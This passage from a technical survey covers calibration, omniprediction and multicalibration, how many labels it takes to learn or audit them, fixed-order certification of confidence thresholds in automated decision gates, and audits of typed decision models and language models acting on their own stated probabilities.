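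Researchers first obtained omnipredictors from multicalibration. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct route that needs only two kinds of test. Decision outcome indistinguishability requires the best response to have nearly the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes. Hypothesis outcome indistinguishability requires the same for every rule in the set. With a tolerance of ε for both, the argument has four steps:

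1. Suppose outcomes really were drawn from the forecasts. The forecast would then be the true probability in each case, so no rule could have a lower average loss than the best response.

2. By the first condition, replacing simulated outcomes with real ones raises the loss from the best response by at most ε.

3. By the second condition, the same replacement lowers the loss from any rule in the set by at most ε.

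4. On real outcomes, the best response therefore loses at most 2ε more than any rule in the set.

The original hospital advisor meets the first condition but not the second. A nurse who never intervenes expects a loss of 0.18, which is the actual loss. If the nurse intervenes only on the first ward, the forecasts imply a loss of (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3)/2 = 0.23, but the actual loss is 0.13. This overestimate of 0.10 makes intervening only on the first ward look worse than never intervening, when it is actually better.

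The first condition depends only on the forecast, so calibration is enough to satisfy it. The second condition is multiaccuracy with the weight ℓ(1, r(x)) − ℓ(0, r(x)), which for the ward rule is −0.4 on the first ward and 0.6 on the second. If all the rules choose between two actions, an advisor that is calibrated and multiaccurate for the groups on which the rules act is an omnipredictor for every bounded loss.

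Gopalan and colleagues also define loss outcome indistinguishability, which applies a single test to the difference between the two losses. It is stricter than omniprediction because it also rules out cases where the best response beats a rule by more than the forecasts imply. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that loss outcome indistinguishability is equivalent in power to calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines calibration and multiaccuracy.

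Omniprediction does not require full calibration. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) shows that an auditor can instead use tests that weight misses by +1 for forecasts below some cutoff and −1 for forecasts above it. For losses between −1 and 1, the error in decision outcome indistinguishability is at most twice the largest gap on these tests. That gap is at most twice the cutoff calibration error, because each test subtracts the misses in one interval from those in another. An auditor who has already measured the cutoff calibration error therefore needs only the multiaccuracy tests to check for omniprediction.

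### Combining the forecast with other knowledge

Omniprediction compares the forecast with rules that use the ward. It does not cover rules that use the ward and the forecast together.

The advisor in the four-row table is calibrated and multiaccurate, so under any loss, following its forecasts does at least as well as any rule based only on the ward. For example, a nurse who loses 0.55 for a needless intervention and 0.45 for a missed complication should intervene when the risk is above 55%. Following the forecast loses 0.155 per patient, while the best rule based only on the ward loses 0.180. But a nurse who ignored the 60% forecasts on the first ward would lose only 0.1425.

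Multicalibration removes this regret because the forecast is calibrated on each ward separately. It is the guarantee to request when users will combine the forecast with other things they know, possibly including their own confidence.

If the losses and rules are known, a narrower check is enough. In 2025 work on swap regret, Lu and colleagues require forecasts to be unbiased, for each pair of actions, across the cases where the forecast recommends the first and the rule recommends the second. Together with a similar condition on the forecast's recommendations alone, this ensures that no rule in the set would have done better across the cases where a user takes a given action.

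The forecasts are too high on average for one group of patients: those the nurse would treat if following the forecast, but would leave untreated if intervening only on the second ward. Their average forecast is 0.6, and their true frequency is 0.5.

### What it costs to build such an advisor

According to Okoroafor and colleagues, the 2023 method for learning an omnipredictor needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. Their own method needs about d/ε², where d measures the complexity of the tests derived from the losses and rules. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the ε factor falls from ten billion to 100. Learning to minimise a single loss needs essentially as many labels as their method, so covering a whole family of losses takes almost no extra labels. But their method is slow to run, and their faster version needs about d/ε⁴ labels.

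Their advisor also draws its forecasts partly at random. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) object that two identical people can then receive different forecasts, and that randomness complicates audits. Fixing the random choices in advance does not always preserve calibration. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, and patients of the same kind look alike. The first kind never has the event, and the second always does. An advisor forecasts 1/3 for two thirds of the first kind and 2/3 for the rest, and reverses the proportions for the second kind. This advisor is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to give every patient of the same kind the same one of these two forecasts, its ECE is at least 1/6.

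Noarov and Roth avoid the problem by estimating the true frequency for common kinds of case as closely as the data allow and keeping the forecast near that estimate. Their advisors give deterministic forecasts and, up to logarithmic factors, need no more labels than randomized advisors for both omniprediction and multicalibration.

Calibrated multiaccuracy, by contrast, requires more labels if the forecasts must be fixed, as Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*. The table ignores constants and further logarithmic factors. G is the number of groups or, for omniprediction, the number of derived tests.

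| Guarantee | Labels needed to learn it | ε = 0.01, G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | log G/ε² | 69,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random forecasts | log G/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 | 169,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed forecasts | log G/ε² + (log G)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 480,000 |
| Multicalibration | log G/ε² + 1/ε³ | 1.07 million |

The order agrees with *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), which argues that calibrated multiaccuracy is strictly harder than omniprediction.

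Multicalibration needs many labels because its tests can weight each forecast value separately. With about 1/ε distinct values, there are about 2^(1/ε) ways to assign them weights of +1 or −1. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, which multiplies the usual 1/ε² by 1/ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this extra factor when the number of groups may grow as the tolerance shrinks.

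If the groups are few and fixed, the number of cases needed falls back to 1/ε², multiplied by at most 2^G for G groups. The provider sorts cases by the combination of groups they belong to and states the frequency observed for each combination. With two wards, the provider states 50% on one and 10% on the other. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

### What it costs to check one

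Auditing a finished advisor against a fixed list of tests takes fewer labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, (2/ε²) · ln(40M) labels are enough to estimate the gaps on all M tests simultaneously to within ε, with 95% confidence. For ε = 0.05, that is about 3,000 labels for one test, 8,500 for a thousand and 14,000 for a million.

In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) replace the logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension for infinite families of tests. This dimension measures how flexibly the tests can respond to different cases. They also recommend choosing tests for the errors that matter most. A self-driving car that fails to detect leaves on the road is less dangerous than one that fails to detect a parked vehicle. An advisor with an average error of 0.2 but a largest test gap of 0.01 may therefore be preferable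 to one whose average error and largest test gap are both 0.1.

Small groups need separate attention because the gap is the error multiplied by the group's share of cases. If forecasts are off by 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of cases, the gap is only 0.002. By the same formula, estimating even one gap to within 0.002 takes about 1.8 million randomly drawn cases. But 185 labels drawn from the group itself are enough to estimate its true frequency to within 0.1.

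Multiaccuracy remains manageable with many classes because each group needs only one test per class, but multicalibration becomes far more demanding. A single probability in steps of 0.1 has 11 possible values, and the logarithm of the number of ways to weight them by +1 or −1 is about 8. With ten classes, there are 92,378 possible forecasts in tenths, and the logarithm is about 64,000. A better method can't remove this growth, because canonical calibration is multicalibration for one group that contains everyone, and the resources it requires grow exponentially with the number of classes.

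Limiting the losses is again the remedy. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) proves that with k classes, multiaccuracy and a limited form of calibration still give an omnipredictor when the weights for both are derived from the stated losses.

The hypothetical medical advisor for conditions A, B and C shows why the multiaccuracy tests are needed even after the strongest calibration. When its provider groups the six forecasts by top answer, the three new forecasts have canonical calibration and the drug user gains 0.083 per case. Suppose a doctor has a blood test that is positive for patients whose original forecasts were (.5, .2, .3), (.3, .5, .2) and (.2, .3, .5). Treating exactly those patients gains 0.20 per case. One multiaccuracy test reveals the problem, because the grouped forecasts imply an average gain of 0 from the drug for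 patients with a positive blood test, while their actual average gain is 0.40.

No audit could have found this if the records had left out the blood test. Even with complete records, a pass covers only the tests in the family. An advisor that states 50% for every patient on the first ward passes every ward test, even if half of them have a risk of 90% and the other half 10%.

Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the event is certain for half of all people and impossible for the rest, but no efficient procedure can tell the two groups apart. An advisor that states 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test, even though 50% is the wrong probability for each person.

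An auditor who doesn't know which groups to check can let a program look for them. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses holdout data to train a model to tell real outcomes from ones simulated from the forecast, and the method also works with more than two classes. The test aims to check whether the forecast equals the true probability in every case, a much stronger condition than calibration. As with the search for the worst cut in decision calibration, a pass may only mean that the training failed to find a difference.

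### Two accurate advisors that recommend different actions

Sometimes the missing information is in a second advisor. In this example, adapted from Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, two advisors assess four kinds of patient:

| Patients | Share | True risk | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 10% | 26% | 26% |
| Q | 10% | 90% | 26% | 90% |
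| R | 10% | 90% | 90% | 26% |
| S | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both advisors are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but a doctor who treats patients with a risk above 50% gets conflicting advice for a fifth of them. All of those patients should be treated, which neither forecast alone reveals.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* gives a procedure that makes two advisors' probabilities agree while reducing squared error, but Du and colleagues show that it can lead to worse decisions. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. The first never has the disease and the second always does. One advisor gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The first advisor's forecasts are too low on average, so the procedure can raise them by 0.2, which makes the two advisors agree exactly. The first advisor's squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36.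 But a doctor who follows that advisor and treats above 0.5 now treats the healthy patients and still leaves the sick ones untreated, so the share of wrong decisions rises from half to all.

Du and colleagues propose a procedure called ReDCal that works on the recommended actions:

1. Find the largest set of cases in which the advisors recommend a particular pair of different actions and at least one of them predicts a clear difference in loss between the two.

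2. Compare the predicted difference with the actual one, and choose the advisor that is further off.

3. Shift that advisor's forecasts on these cases by its average miss.

4. Apply decision calibration within the set, so that the new forecasts do not lead to some third, worse action.

5. Repeat until every such set is small.

The squared error falls at each round, and users' losses rise by at most an amount the provider can make as small as desired. In the four-patient example, ReDCal raises Advisor 1's forecast for Q to 90% and Advisor 2's for R to 90%. The advisors then agree on every patient and recommend the right treatment for each. But both still forecast 26% for P, whose true risk is 10%, so agreement between advisors is not evidence that their probabilities are right. After running ReDCal, the provider should recalibrate both advisors on all cases.

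In tests on ImageNet with two standard image classifiers, random losses and ten actions, ReDCal reduced decision loss on new images more than the earlier procedure did. The earlier procedure sometimes increased that loss, although it reduced squared error more than ReDCal did. Running ReDCal after ordinary decision calibration reduced decision loss more than decision calibration alone.

The repair in these experiments used 40,000 labelled images. With the tolerances chosen for 100 classes, the theoretical bound is about 10¹⁸ labels, even with a hidden constant of 1 and without logarithmic factors. The results therefore support the method in practice but not its guarantee at that sample size.

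### Can one forecast serve every decision?

In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman imagines a state with two dimensions and two equally well-calibrated advisors. One predicts the first dimension perfectly but gives no information about the second, and the other does the reverse. Which advisor is better depends on the decision. Once a developer has trained a model for one loss, it is hard to recover the information it left out.

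Omniprediction partly solves this problem. If the stated rules include some that predict the second dimension, an advisor that ignores that dimension fails the multiaccuracy tests. The provider can then correct the advisor without knowing which loss each user has. But "every decision" only means every loss in the family, and the advisor only has to do as well as the stated rules, so a poor advisor can pass if all of those rules are poor.

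Hullman also doubts that the theory works in practice. She had heard several theorists suggest that communicating uncertainty is easy because one could "just use a multicalibrated model", but she found few experiments. She asks what researchers should do when there are many possible diagnoses or features. The resources needed for multicalibration grow exponentially with the number of classes, which supports her doubt, as does the gap between theoretical bounds and actual sample sizes.

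The case for one forecast is stronger for yes-or-no outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues obtained calibrated multiaccuracy with fewer than 100 lines of Python by alternating between ordinary regression and recalibration. In their preliminary experiments, the resulting advisor matched or beat the best linear model fitted to each of several common losses. They compared it only with linear models, so the results provide little evidence about users with better information.

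Hullman contrasts two positions in research on medical risk prediction. One is that calibration for every combination of patient characteristics is utopian and not worth pursuing. The other is that achieving it takes too much data, but testing for it can still reveal which groups have poorly calibrated forecasts. The second position is more convincing because a hospital can check a thousand named groups with several thousand labels, provided none is too small, and can sample the small groups separately.

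## When software acts on the stated confidence

A nurse can correct a forecast using knowledge of the ward, but a program has only what its code reads, often a single number. A support system might route a message to billing automatically when the advisor gives "billing" a probability of 0.97, and pass it to a person when the top probability is lower. A moderation filter might publish a post, block it or hold it for review. Rules like these are threshold gates, in which the program acts alone when the probability reaches a threshold and escalates the remaining cases.

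### Typed decision models

In 2026 several companies and research groups released models built for this use. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, call them typed decision models. Each request contains text or data, a question and a list of options described in words. The model returns a probability for every option in one pass. The caller can change the options from one request to the next, unlike the fixed classes of an ordinary classifier.

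Brom and Weigang audited two of them. Jev is a closed model that the company TypeSafe offers through an online interface, and Laya has public weights. TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibrated decisions, but it has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward. Laya's code trains it partly with proper scoring rules, under which stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Training with these rules does not ensure that the finished model is calibrated on a customer's data.

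The number labelled "confidence" is not always a probability. With k options and a top probability p, Jev reports a confidence of (kp − 1)/(k − 1), so with five options a probability of 0.90 appears as 0.875. Laya's "confidence" field uses another formula, which can rank cases differently. A specification should therefore set the threshold on the top probability itself.

### From a calibrated score to an accuracy promise

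A gate can be set to minimize cost. If a wrong automatic action costs as much as ten human reviews, the program should act alone when the top probability is above 0.9. This is the rule for abstaining at a fixed cost, so it needs only confidence calibration (which Brom and Weigang call top-label calibration). In their Portuguese test, the cost per case at this threshold was equal to 0.99 human reviews with one uncalibrated version of Laya and 0.79 after temperature scaling. With Jev it was 0.248, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to labelled cases. If some wrong answers cost more than others, the program needs a separate threshold for each answer. It then needs top-label calibration in this report's sense, which is stricter than confidence calibration.

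Many operators instead want a guarantee that at least 95% of the automatic decisions are right. Perfect confidence calibration would ensure this at a threshold of 0.95, but a low measured calibration error does not. If a gate accepts a share s of all cases, accuracy on the accepted cases can fall below their average confidence by as much as ECE/s. Jev's ECE in Portuguese was 0.020, so with a gate that accepts 80% of cases, accuracy could be up to 2.5 percentage points below average confidence. That gap is larger than the entire 1% error rate that a 99% guarantee allows.

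According to TypeSafe's documentation, outcomes with probability 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", a claim Brom and Weigang could test literally. Jev gave 1.00 to 728 Portuguese answers, of which 724 were right, and to 780 English answers, of which 776 were right. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upward. The results contradict the literal claim but are compatible with calibration at 0.995 or above.

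### Certifying a threshold

An auditor can test the promise directly, which takes far fewer labels than estimating a general calibration error. Suppose someone has fixed a threshold in advance, and all n labelled cases above it turn out right. If the true accuracy were below α, the chance of such a clean sample would be less than αⁿ. The sample therefore supports the promise with 95% confidence once

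αⁿ ≤ 0.05

For α = 0.95 this takes 59 cases, and for α = 0.99 it takes 299. If the sample contains one wrong answer, the numbers rise to 93 and 473. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calculates for moderation and safety checks that, at 90% confidence, 45 cases without errors support an error rate of at most 5%, and 22 support a rate of at most 10%.

Only cases above the threshold count, so a gate that accepts 40% of its traffic needs about 150 randomly drawn labels to get 59 that count. Setting a separate threshold for each answer multiplies the number of labels needed. In the audit of Jev and Laya, a sample of 1,000 cases contained about 17 cases for each of 59 predicted answers, too few to certify any answer separately even at 95%.

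Usually nobody knows a good threshold in advance, so an operator tries many. The obvious method, which Brom and Weigang call the point rule, takes the lowest threshold whose accuracy in the sample reaches the target. It tends to pick a threshold whose true accuracy is close to the target, and the promise then fails about half the time. Testing each threshold at 95% confidence and keeping any that passes is safer but still unsound, because every test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

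Testing in a fixed order solves this. The auditor starts with the highest threshold and computes a p-value, the chance of so few wrong answers if the true accuracy were exactly α. If the p-value is at most 0.05, the auditor moves to the next lower threshold. At the first failure the auditor stops and uses the last threshold that passed. Here is an invented sample for a promise of 95%:

| Threshold | Cases accepted | Wrong | p-value | Result |
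|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.037 | pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 0.009 | pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 0.065 | fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 0.036 | not tested |
| 0.60 | 600 | 29 | 0.47 | not tested |

The auditor chooses 0.95. The point rule would choose 0.60, where 95.2% of the sample is right, and a rule that kept the lowest passing threshold would choose 0.80. Because the auditor tests the thresholds in a fixed order, they don't need to correct for the number of thresholds. To end at a bad threshold, they must first pass the earliest bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The auditor should leave out any threshold with too few cases to pass even without an error, because it would stop the procedure as soon as it was tested.

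This procedure is a form of Learn then Test, a general method for choosing settings with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from the traffic the gate will handle and did not influence the list of thresholds. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses 250 decisions to build the list and a separate set to certify it, with only one decision per patient so that the cases are independent. *Available Guardrails* (2026) lists what an auditor must fix before drawing the certification sample: the score, the groups that will get their own certificate, the order of the thresholds within each group, and the population the sample represents.

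### The audit of Jev and Laya

Brom and Weigang took 2,000 short requests to a virtual assistant, in Portuguese and in English, and asked each model which of five intents matched. To measure how often each rule's guarantee failed, they treated the 2,000 cases as the whole population and drew thousands of labelled samples from it. They used each rule to set a threshold on every sample, then checked the accuracy of the accepted cases in the full set. They counted a guarantee as broken if it failed in clearly more than 5% of the samples. They repeated this for different versions of Laya, other languages and four other tasks, for a total of 190 evaluations.

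| Advisor | Evaluations | Promise kept, point rule | Promise kept, fixed order | Automatic decisions per 1,000, point rule | Automatic decisions per 1,000, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 5 | 18 | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 5 | 82 | 277 | 89 |
| Laya after fine-tuning | 90 | 32 | 90 | 737 | 652 |

The point rule failed to meet its guarantee in 147 of the 190 evaluations, while fixed-order testing met it in all of them. Fixed-order testing requires more human review, and the increase is largest for the weakest model. Rounding adds to the review needed for Jev, because about three quarters of its answers have a top probability of exactly 1.00 and no threshold can separate the safer ones among them.

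A third rule uses a Bayesian lower bound and keeps the lowest threshold that passes, even if higher ones fail, like the choice of 0.80 in the invented sample. If there are no errors, a threshold can pass with 58 cases for 95% and 298 for 99%, one fewer than the fixed-order test needs. The rule allowed more automatic decisions on average across 128 evaluations and clearly missed its target in only one, but it carries no guarantee. Brom and Weigang suggest comparing the thresholds the two rules choose on the operator's own sample. If the lower threshold accepts many more cases, it may be unsafe.

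The fixed-order test's perfect record depends on drawing the labelled samples from the same 2,000 cases that define success. When Brom and Weigang checked the gates on about 3,000 fresh requests per language from the same dataset, the certified thresholds met their guarantee in four of six cases. In one of the other two, the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of Laya fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and its certified guarantee of 99% failed in 30% of the samples.

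On some tasks, no threshold can be certified. In one of the four other tasks, Jev predicts a fact-checker's six-level rating of a political claim from the claim alone. Jev was right in 45% of the 20 cases where it was most confident, and no rule accepted any cases at a promise of 90%. A rule can't be more accurate than the input allows. When Brom and Weigang merged the six ratings into true and false, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident decisions were right, so a promise of 90% became possible for a small share of claims.

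### Other languages, typing errors and new tasks

A company might certify a gate in English and then use it in every locale. Brom and Weigang tested this with translations of the same requests. When they chose a threshold for Jev on English cases, the 95% guarantee held in 8 of 51 other locales, and fixed-order testing did no better than the point rule. In the other 43, the guarantee failed in 31% to 100% of the samples. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, so a routine calibration check would not have revealed the failures.

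The gate failed because its accuracy in English was only slightly above the promised level. It accepted more than 99% of the English cases and was right in 96.2% of those, 1.2 percentage points above the promise. The guarantee held in every locale where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and failed in every locale where it fell by 1.2 points or more. An operator can calculate this margin, the certified accuracy minus the promised accuracy, before entering a new market.

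Ordinary typing errors have the same effect. The researchers misspelled some of the words, and in some versions also swapped words and removed accents and punctuation. This lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but a 95% guarantee certified on clean text failed in 9 of 12 noisy conditions for Jev and in 11 of 12 for the fine-tuned Laya. A single typo, chosen to do the most damage, changed Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Across both languages and up to three typos, the overturned decisions had a median probability of 0.9999 before the typos were added. Adding noise to half of the training cases raised Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6% without a measurable loss on clean text.

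The probabilities can become unreliable on new tasks. Jev's ECE was 0.020 on the Portuguese requests but 0.076 on news headlines and 0.171 on tweets about finance. A certificate should therefore name the language, the task and the condition of the text, and the labelled sample should contain the same kinds of mistakes as the traffic.

### Drift after the gate is running

A properly certified gate can still fail when the traffic changes. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests with a change partway through, either new topics or two pairs of labels that swapped meaning. They divided each stream into windows of 500 requests and counted the windows after the change in which fewer than 95% of the automatic decisions were right.

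| Response to the change | Windows below the promise, new topics | Windows below the promise, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain when a Bayesian monitor signals trouble | 86% | 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Certify the threshold again in every window | 37% | 21% |

The researchers preregistered the claim that the monitor with retraining would be the cheaper choice, but the results did not support it. The monitor received only about 25 labelled automatic decisions per window, so it reacted late, typically about 1,900 to 2,800 requests after the change. It did avoid needless retraining when the change was harmless.

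Recertifying the threshold in every window worked best because it made the gate stricter, but it required many more reviews. It used 302 labels per 1,000 requests when new topics appeared and 572 when labels were swapped, compared with 110 and 133 for the monitor. Even so, the guarantee failed in more than a third of the windows after new topics appeared. After a change that large, the operator has to stop the gate or replace the model.

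### Picking the highest score

A program's design can also spoil a score's calibration, even when the traffic stays the same. Suppose the program generates several candidate answers to a question, gets an advisor's probability that each is right, and returns the answer with the highest probability.

Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the advisor scores every candidate 0.9 and every candidate is right. The other half are hard, and every candidate is wrong. On hard questions, the advisor scores a candidate 0.9 one time in nine and 0 otherwise. Among all candidates scored 0.9, right ones outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so 90% are right. Candidates scored 0 are always wrong, so single scores are perfectly calibrated.

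Now the program picks the best of N candidates. An easy question still returns a right answer with a score of 0.9. A hard question returns a wrong answer with the same score whenever at least one of its N candidates gets 0.9, which has probability 1 − (8/9)ᴺ. The share of right answers among those returned with 0.9 is therefore

1 / (2 − (8/9)ᴺ)

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
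| Right when the returned score is 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 54% | 51% |

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in their own decision models. When their 9-billion-parameter model gave single answers a confidence of 80% to 90%, 92% of them were right. When the program picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers, only 78% of the picks in that confidence range were right. With 16 candidates, confidence in the selected answers was too high in 111 of 113 pairings of an answer-writing model with a scoring model, even though the researchers had first calibrated the scores on single answers.

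They also prove when to expect this. Suppose that easier questions tend to get higher scores, and that an answer with a given score is at least as likely to be right on an easier question. Then adding candidates can never raise the accuracy at a given score. On a hard question, more candidates mean more chances for a wrong answer to get a high score by luck.

Certifying a threshold on single answers does not reliably limit errors when the threshold is applied to the best of several answers. With the best of 16 answers and a promised error rate of at most 5%, thresholds that had passed a fixed-order test on single answers produced too many errors in 44 of 67 combinations, while thresholds certified on the selected answers did so in none.

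To repair the scores, Zhuang and colleagues run the whole program on labelled questions and fit a correction to the answers it returns. The correction uses the winning score, the number of candidates and their average score. In the example with easy and hard questions, the average score is 0.9 on every easy question and about 0.1 on a typical hard one, so it nearly always identifies the questions on which the winning score is misleading. In the developers' own measurements over 184 settings, the gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from 11.7 points of underconfidence to 20.5 points of overconfidence before the correction, and was at most 2.7 points in either direction after it. On datasets not used to fit the correction, they still measured up to 6.1 points of overconfidence.

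Programs that send uncertain cases to a slower model, or let the same model reason for longer, have a related problem, since they can meet an overall error target while getting many of those cases wrong. Suppose 90% of the accepted cases take the direct route, and 2% of those are wrong. An overall error rate of 5% then allows an error rate of 32% on the other route. In one test of a StartLux model, with the usual thresholds and a target of 5%, about 28% of the accepted decisions on the reasoning route were wrong. An operator who cares about the error rate on each route should certify each one separately.

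### Language models acting on their own probabilities

A developer can tell a language model how bad each outcome would be and let it choose the action, instead of applying a threshold to its stated probability in code. The model's choice may then not follow from the probability it states.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two possible faults. Write p* for the true probability and p̂ for the stated one. The extra loss from the model's action splits into

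total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

Belief loss is the extra expected loss, under the true probability p*, from taking the action that would be best if the stated probability p̂ were true. The residual is the change in expected loss, also under p*, from taking the model's chosen action instead of that one. Suppose a needless intervention has a loss of 0.3 and a missed case a loss of 0.7, so intervening is better when the probability is above 0.3. If the true probability is 0.2, intervening loses 0.24 on average and waiting loses 0.14. A model that states 0.4 and intervenes has a belief loss of 0.10 and no residual. A model that states 0.2 but intervenes has no belief loss and a residual of 0.10. If a model states 0.4 but waits, its residual is −0.10, which cancels its belief loss of 0.10.

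Sun and colleagues gave models small tables of past cases from which they could work out the exact probability. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on the simplest tables. With five features per case, Gemini and Claude made errors, mainly because they got the probability wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning often chose the wrong action even on simple tables. When the researchers gave it the probability directly, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

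Small models do much worse. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, the size that companies run on their own hardware. When asked for a short answer, every model contradicted its stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions. The stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise when only the payoffs changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions in three of the larger models.

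Fine-tuning on worked decisions removed much of the problem, but less of it when the test described the costs in an unfamiliar way, for instance as a bet when the training examples had described insurance. It also improved the models' detection of prompts that left out a cost needed for the decision. Before training, again with short answers, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93%.

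Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the most capable models. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision under stated costs or betting odds. For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted the held-out answers well, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. These models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number. Weaker models were much less predictable.

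This agreement concerns consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. But it suggests that a capable model's stated probability is worth auditing, because it is connected to what the model does. With a small model, or with reasoning switched off, it is safer to ask for the probability before mentioning any payoffs and to have ordinary code compare it with the threshold.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

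A gate's decision may also depend on how the developer phrases the question. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev about 160 texts that each had exactly one of three labels. They asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what Jev's random variation between identical requests would explain. When they asked about each of the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. In 32 of 480 pairs, Jev gave a statement and its negation probabilities on the same side of 50%, so a program with a threshold there would accept both or reject both.

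The open language model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first output token. Jev's developer says it does not guarantee such identities. The check needs no labels, and the requests to Jev cost less than eight cents in total, so an operator can easily run the check before paying for an audit.

The type of question matters too. Chen and Li found that Jev's yes-or-no and multiple-choice interfaces led to different actions. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, confirms that question type matters on 92 problems with known probabilities. Jev's average error was 0.082 for yes-or-no questions and 0.236 for a choice between "true" and "false". In one of Porcedda's examples, a correction fitted to the benchmark lowers a choice probability from 0.632 to 0.400, which reverses the best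 action.

Finally, the order of the options can change the answer. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Jev 1,700 exam questions with the options in eight different orders. Accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than two percentage points. But the newer version, which got 840 questions wrong in the original order, got 1,079 wrong at least once over the eight orders. Asking again in the same order changed far fewer answers, so repeating a request does not test for this weakness. Answers that were the same in all eight orders were still often wrong, so agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

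A certificate therefore covers the request in the form the auditor tested. If the wording, question type or option order can vary in use, the labelled sample has to vary them in the same way.

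## When a person weighs the advice against their own judgement

A doctor has usually examined the patient and formed an opinion before reading an advisor's probability. The decision depends on both the opinion and the probability, but the theory of best responses doesn't account for the opinion.

Real users give their own opinion a lot of weight. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence people expressed before seeing the AI's answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an answer that contradicted theirs. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people adjusted their response only about half the time after seeing advice, although the advice was more accurate than they were.

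### When two high values should mean less trust

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study a person who decides whether to act based on a yes-or-no event. The person has some confidence h that the event will happen, then sees the advisor's probability b. The researchers assume the person follows a monotone rule, meaning that someone who would act at one pair of values would also act if either value were higher and everything else stayed the same. For example, a doctor who treats when both values are 0.7 also treats when both are 0.8.

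Calibration can provably make the best decisions unreachable for a person who weighs the advice against their own judgement. There are infinitely many situations in which the advisor is perfectly calibrated and the event is more frequent when the person is more confident, yet every monotone rule does worse than the best rule.

A small example shows how. Suppose that acting yields 0.5 if the event happens and −0.5 if it does not, while not acting yields 0. The expected gain from acting is then the event's probability minus 0.5. These four combinations are equally common:

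| Person's confidence | Advisor's probability | True frequency | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The advisor is calibrated, because 0.3 and 0.9 average to 0.6, and 0.8 and 0 average to 0.4. The person's confidence is also informative, because the event happens in 55% of cases when that confidence is high and 45% when it is low.

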